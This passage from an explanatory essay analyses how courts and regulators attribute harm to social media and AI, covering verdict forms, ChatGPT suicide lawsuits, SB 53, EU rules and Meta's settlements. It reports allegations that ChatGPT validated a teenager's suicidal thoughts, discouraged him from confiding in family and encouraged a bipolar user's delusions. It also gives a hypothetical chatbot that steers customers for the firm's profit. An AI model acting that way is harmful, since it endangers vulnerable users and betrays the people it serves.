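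In March 2026 the jury found both companies liable. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contain the same seven questions. The first two are whether the company was negligent in designing or operating its platform, and whether that negligence was a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M. The others concern the company's knowledge of the danger and its failure to warn users. The jurors answered yes to all seven for both companies. None of the questions covers whether K.G.M. was already ill or how much worse she became.

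Jurors used another form, *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, to set the amount. Question A asks for K.G.M.'s damages as a single figure, and Question B asks what percentage of responsibility for her harm to assign to each party. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and later added $3 million in punitive damages:

| | Meta | YouTube | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
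| Responsibility | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Compensation | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The 70% and 30% divide responsibility between two companies. They don't measure how much of K.G.M.'s depression was caused by Instagram or by social media as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that jurors valued all her losses at $10 million and thought that $7 million of them would have occurred anyway. They would award $3 million and could divide it 70 to 30. If they instead valued her losses at $3 million and blamed the platforms for all of them, they could fill in the forms the same way. The share of her harm due to social media would be 30% in the first case and 100% in the second.

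The punitive damages, which are meant to punish the companies and deter others, don't measure her harm either, so only half of the $6 million can reflect what she lost.

California has standard jury instructions on aggravated conditions and on unusually susceptible plaintiffs. The aggravation instruction, which Advocate Magazine's *The eggshell plaintiff* reproduces, requires jurors to compensate a plaintiff for the effect of wrongful conduct on an existing "physical or emotional condition". The susceptibility instruction would prevent them from reducing the award on the ground that a child from a happier home might have been less affected. If K.G.M.'s jurors received and followed the aggravation instruction, the $3 million covers only the worsening. The verdict forms don't record whether the judge gave either instruction, or whether the jurors subtracted anything for her earlier troubles.

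On June 9, 2026, Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused Meta and Google's request to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Insurance Journal, she found "substantial evidence" that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M., regardless of the content K.G.M. saw there. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes Kuhl's finding that there was enough evidence to show those features were a substantial factor in the harm. These findings support the jury's conclusion that Instagram contributed to the harm, but they aren't an estimate of how much of K.G.M.'s illness it caused.

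Meta filed a notice of appeal in early July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube was also appealing by July 15 (KFBK News Radio, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta reached a settlement with state attorneys general in August (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

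In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to Edelson PC (2026), the family's law firm, the complaint alleges that the GPT-4o model made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a November court filing in which OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts, among other risk factors, for several years before he used it. The company also says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

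OpenAI has a defense on causation if Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts show that he would have died at the same time without ChatGPT. The thoughts alone are weak evidence of this, because most people who have them do not die by suicide. If they show only that he was more vulnerable than other users, the eggshell rule prevents OpenAI from using them to reduce the damages it owes.

The aggravation rule is also harder to apply to a death than to a worsening depression, because a death can't be divided into preexisting and added harm. According to OpenAI, Adam's earlier condition included suicidal thoughts, but the suit concerns his death. His earlier health could still affect damages if, for example, the evidence showed that illness would have reduced his future earnings anyway.

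ChatGPT's directions to seek help are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, and they may have reduced the danger, but they don't settle causation. The family alleges that other replies increased the danger, and counting the helpful messages can't show which replies had the greater effect. A court would have to compare what happened with what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had responded as the family says it should have.

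The case has not been decided. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists it among the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, a group of lawsuits handled by one judge. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The group had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

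### A suit by a man with bipolar disorder

A suit filed in San Francisco in July 2026 fits the aggravation rule more closely. Michael Lines has bipolar disorder and was already having a manic episode when he used ChatGPT in 2025. *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) reports his allegations that he told the chatbot about his diagnosis and medication, and that it encouraged his delusions instead of directing him to professional help. He attempted suicide and survived. He alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attempt, and says his chat logs show that the AI "exacerbated my mental health episode". He is asking for a jury trial, damages and a court order requiring better safeguards.

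If Lines proves that OpenAI acted wrongfully, his episode should be compared with how it would have gone without that conduct. A manic episode can get worse or better within days, so records of earlier episodes might be a better guide to this than his health when he opened the app. In an invented example, a person's previous episodes each lasted about four weeks and cost $20,000, while one involving a chatbot lasted ten weeks and cost $60,000. The worsening would be $40,000 if the latest episode would otherwise have been like the earlier ones. The company could answer that the latest episode was more severe from the start, or that the person had stopped taking medication.

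A suicide attempt may need to be assessed separately. If jurors found that Lines would not have attempted suicide without the chatbot's replies, OpenAI would owe him damages for all the harm from the attempt, even though he was already ill. If they found that the replies only prolonged his delusions, it would owe him damages for the extra time he was delusional.

His disclosure of the diagnosis could help show that OpenAI should have recognized the danger and responded more carefully, but it doesn't change how much his condition worsened. Under the eggshell rule, OpenAI would owe the same compensation for the worsening even if he had never mentioned his illness, provided he could still prove the company was at fault.

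## Using the estimate in regulation and public claims

Knowing AI's share of a harm isn't enough to decide how much to compensate someone or which regulation to adopt. A court compensating one person needs to know how much worse off she is. A regulator chooses among measures that affect millions of people, so it usually needs to know how much harm each would prevent and at what cost.

Suppose a regulator is considering a separate rule for each of two invented harms. The first is a common online scam that catches a million people a year, and AI adds 2% of the cases. The second is blackmail with fabricated intimate pictures, which affects another 5,000 people a year, and AI adds 60% of the cases.

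| | Scam | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a year | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| AI's share | 2% | 60% |
| Cases AI adds | 20,000 | 3,000 |
| Cases the rule would prevent | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| Yearly cost of the rule | $100 million | $24 million |
| Cost per case prevented | $50,000 | $10,000 |

AI accounts for a larger share of blackmail cases, but it adds almost seven times as many scam cases. The rule against blackmail would still prevent more cases than the rule against scams, at a fifth of the cost per case. That could happen if most of the pictures used for blackmail came from a few tools that are easy to restrict, while scammers could go back to older methods. The regulator also has to consider how bad each case is, because spending $50,000 to prevent one scam makes no sense if a typical victim loses $200.

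A technology company could truthfully say that AI causes only 2% of scams, and a campaigner that it causes 60% of blackmail, but neither percentage shows how many cases AI causes. Anyone who publishes a share should also give the number of cases.

### What three laws require

None of these laws requires anyone to calculate AI's share of a harm:

| Law | Causal test | Number required |
|---|---|---|
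| California's SB 53 | The model would "materially contribute" to a disaster | Size of the disaster, but not the model's share |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | The risk stems from a service's design, functioning or use | None |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The defect caused the damage, which courts sometimes presume | None |

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the bill, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

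Suppose terrorists kill 60 people using stolen chemicals, a chemist's help and a model's advice. The incident could qualify even if the advice was the least important of the three. But the law doesn't define "material contribution" or specify how to count the deaths if the terrorists would have killed 55 people without the model.

The law excludes risks from information that people could find in a substantially similar form elsewhere, but only if the other source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore use a textbook as the baseline, but not a rival's chatbot. This condition prevents risk creep for this kind of risk.

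Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to, for example, elections, public health and children. According to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, they must examine "whether and how" factors including recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising influence these risks. The article does not require them to measure how much each factor contributes, and it sets no baseline. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* calls such assessments of content moderation "unknown territory" for companies, academics and regulators.

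A platform could therefore report every year that its algorithm contributes to eating disorders without estimating how many cases. But it must consider the severity and probability of each risk, which is hard to do well without at least a rough estimate.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for people harmed by defective products that companies place on the market after December 8, 2026. It counts software as a product and medically recognized psychological damage as harm. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. The court must also presume the link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the person shows that a link is likely.

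The company can try to rebut either presumption, but a low attributable fraction would be weak evidence against it, because the fraction is only a minimum for the probability of causation.

The directive also prevents a company from paying less because a third party contributed to the damage. If a defective chatbot and a school bully together caused a teenager's breakdown, the company could owe compensation for all of it. A regulator would learn little from such a judgment about how much of the country's teenage depression was due to chatbots.

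### An abatement order in New Mexico

Governments also sue companies to recover the public cost of problems with many causes. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) describes a case in which a judge used attributable fractions and then divided the cost.

In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer-protection law 75,000 times. The penalty was $375 million, the maximum of $5,000 for each violation, so calculating it required no estimate of harm. In August, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were also a public nuisance, meaning they interfered with rights the public shares. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million for abatement, or measures to reduce the harm. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* compares this payment to funding an environmental cleanup.

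In the nuisance ruling, Biedscheid found that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*. He also relied on estimates that Zachary Ward, an expert witness, had made from a state survey of young people, though the quoted finding includes no percentage. Ward concluded that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. These children were 21% of those with any concern, which implies that nearly half of all children in the age group had a concern (10 ÷ 21 = 48%).

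Ward's estimates for single problems included 26% for symptoms of depression and 40% for disordered eating among middle schoolers. These can exceed 21% because a child counts toward the 21% only if she would have had no concerns without social media. A girl who is depressed because of social media, but would have slept badly anyway, counts toward the depression figure but not the 21%.

A child who sued with only the 21% as evidence would fall far short of showing that social media more likely than not caused her illness. The state didn't have to identify which children social media had harmed, so it could use an estimate for the whole group. The estimate may still be wrong. Meta's expert criticized it, though Biedscheid found the expert's own presentation of the data incomplete. A survey also can't easily show whether social media made children unhappy or unhappy children used it more.

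New Mexico had asked for $3.7 billion (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge*). Biedscheid shortened the state's plan from 15 years to five, because a longer one would pay for treating harms that don't exist yet. He refused to fund new hospitals or clinics, and he reduced the amount to reflect Meta's market share, because Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and others had contributed to the same harms. If the state's figure spread spending equally over 15 years, the shorter period alone would reduce it to about $1.2 billion, and the other changes would have cut that amount by more than half.

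As in the DES case, market share divides a cost among companies but does not remove the part due to other causes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating every affected child costs $1 billion, social media accounts for 21% of the cases, and one company has half the market. Applying both figures gives $105 million for that company, while applying only its market share gives $500 million.

Market share can also be a poor measure of each platform's contribution. Biedscheid noted that criminals mainly use Snapchat for sextortion (blackmail over sexual images). Splitting the cost of sextortion among platforms by market share would therefore charge Meta too much.

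Ward compared the present with a world in which children had no exposure to social media. The order still lets them use Facebook and Instagram for up to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, but requires Meta to hide like counts by default and stop most notifications at night and during school. These measures could prevent much less harm than he attributed to social media. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* describes their effectiveness as unresolved and reports that Meta planned to appeal.

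### Meta's settlement with the states

Later in August, Meta agreed to a much larger payment without anyone establishing a share of harm. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, is worth up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion.

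According to the Oregon Department of Justice's copy of the *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the main claims in the states' lawsuit were that Meta had violated state consumer-protection laws by misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms, and that it had violated a federal privacy law by collecting data from children under 13. Meta disputed both claims. The states could in principle win on either one without showing how much teenage depression Instagram caused.

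A judge had to approve the settlement, and the test was whether it was "fair, reasonable and equitable" and consistent with the law and public policy. To show that it was, the two sides cited years of litigation, negotiations between experienced lawyers, and the substantial changes Meta would make, but their motion contains no estimate of harm.

We also can't infer Meta's share of the harm from the settlement amount. *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (Insurance Journal, 2026) explains that Meta has to pay $12.19 billion over ten years and will owe the rest only if other platforms agree to similar safety terms and payments. Those platforms' decisions don't change the harm Meta has already done. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports that Meta had told the court its penalties could reach $1.4 trillion,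 though legal experts thought this unlikely or impossible. The settlement is about 1% of that figure, but this percentage doesn't measure Meta's share of the harm either.

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. If other platforms accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and the block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This condition addresses displacement, since a teenager who reaches Instagram's limit might otherwise spend another hour on TikTok.

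An independent auditor will assess how well the changes work. The audit could eventually show how much harm these limits prevent, which would be more useful to other regulators than the size of the payment. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Those plaintiffs may still have to prove what Meta's platforms did to them.

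### Proving harm to a group

Private plaintiffs might also be able to rely on group figures. Wilf-Townsend (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (Washington University Law Review) that class actions could provide a remedy for AI harms that nobody can prove individually.

In one of his examples, a brokerage firm must act in its customers' interests, but its chatbot favors products that earn the firm more. The chatbot recommends these products to 5,000 customers, when a fair one would have recommended them to 4,000. The firm has wrongly steered 1,000 people, but nobody can tell which ones. The chatbot's answers vary at random, so the same customer might get a different recommendation on a second try. Running every customer through a fair chatbot wouldn't identify them either, because two equally fair systems can treat the same person differently.

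Wilf-Townsend suggests calculating the damages for 1,000 people and dividing them among all 5,000, an approach that the legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed for toxic substances. Suppose each wrongly steered customer lost $500, so that the total loss was $500,000:

| Rule | Each customer receives | Firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| Each must show that causation is more likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Proportionate damages | $100 | $500,000 |
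| Full damages for everyone | $500 | $2.5 million |

Only proportionate damages make the firm pay for the harm it did. But as Wilf-Townsend acknowledges, the people the firm harmed get a fifth of what they lost, and 4,000 others get money for a loss they didn't suffer. Courts have been reluctant to adopt proportionate damages on their own, so they may require legislation.

The result is also only as accurate as the baseline. If a fair chatbot would have recommended the products to 4,500 people, the firm should pay half as much. The approach suits financial losses better than depression, which varies in severity and may have arisen from very different conversations. Wilf-Townsend himself warns that personalized AI can make it harder to combine claims.

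Lawmakers can make the use of a forbidden tool enough for liability, so that no one has to prove the tool caused harm. Wilf-Townsend cites *Baker v. CVS*, in which a job applicant alleges that a video interview scored by AI was an illegal lie detector test. On that theory, everyone who took the test has a claim, whether or not they lost the job because of it. This rule is easy to apply to a large group, but the payments may bear little relation to the harm.

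He also considers wrongs that exist only at the group level. A language model might work just as well without any one little-known author's book, but be useless if all such books were removed. No single author could then show that the company profited from using her work, though the authors together could. The two interchangeable fraud models raise the same problem, except that the group is on the side causing the harm. Courts have no general rule that lets a group recover when no member has a valid claim, so these authors might need a new law too.

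### Acting before the share is known

Reliably estimating AI's share of a harm can take years, and companies may have replaced the product by then. Nobody can calculate AI's share of a harm that hasn't happened yet, such as a biological attack enabled by advanced AI, which was one of the concerns that led California's legislature to pass SB 53.

A rule based on a mistaken estimate can cost a great deal without preventing any harm. It can also take away something that helps people or push them toward a worse substitute. Biedscheid refused to ban endless scrolling and autoplay on Meta's platforms partly because Meta's competitors use them too, so a ban on Meta alone could threaten its business. He thought legislatures and government agencies should regulate features that the whole industry uses.

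The choice depends partly on whether the regulator can learn from a rule and repeal it. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year. If it works, it prevents 3,000 cases a year worth $10,000 each, for a net gain of $20 million. If it doesn't, the $10 million is wasted. A study would show which is true after two years. The table gives the average net benefit over ten years for two starting estimates of the chance that the rule works:

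| Policy | 50% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never check | $50 million | −$25 million |
| Wait for the study, then act only if the rule works | $80 million | $40 million |
| Act now, study the rule, and repeal it if it fails | $90 million | $35 million |

Acting now and studying the rule is best if the rule has an even chance of success, but waiting is slightly better if the chance is 25%. The case for acting early is stronger if the harm is irreversible, as a death is, and weaker if the rule would be hard to repeal. The calculation depends on the effect of the rule, not on AI's share of the harm. For example, a regulator can test whether a nighttime block improves teenagers' mental health without knowing how much of their depression is due to social media, if a staggered roll-out leaves a comparison group.

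### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes an estimate of AI's share should tell readers what the estimate depends on. The table shows what a report on the invented town with the companion chatbot could contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm | New cases of depression among 100,000 adults in one year |
| Baseline | The same year without the chatbot |
| Exposure | Any use of the chatbot, which covers 30,000 adults |
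| Method | Comparison with non-users, adjusted for loneliness, assuming that the chatbot causes the difference |
| Estimate and range | 750 of 11,500 cases (6.5%); none if depression leads to chatbot use and not the reverse; 1,825 (15.9%) if users' withdrawal also harms their friends |
| Displacement | Some users would have turned to a rival's chatbot, so withdrawing this one might prevent fewer than 750 cases |
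| Interactions | 540 of the 750 additional cases are among lonely users |
| Data | The company holds the usage logs, and researchers relied on a survey |

Even a short press release should include the number of cases, the baseline and the range, as in "About 750 of last year's 11,500 cases of depression would not have occurred without the chatbot, though the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 1,800." A headline that 6.5% of depression is due to AI would leave out the uncertainty and attribute one chatbot's estimated effect to AI in general.

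Readers also need to know who holds the data, because that determines who can check the estimate. If only the company has the usage logs, it can publish favorable results and withhold others. Rules that the European Commission (2025) adopted to supplement the Digital Services Act require the largest platforms and search engines to share data with vetted researchers. A smaller chatbot company would fall outside those rules, so a report that relies on its logs should state whether independent researchers can see them, and on what terms.
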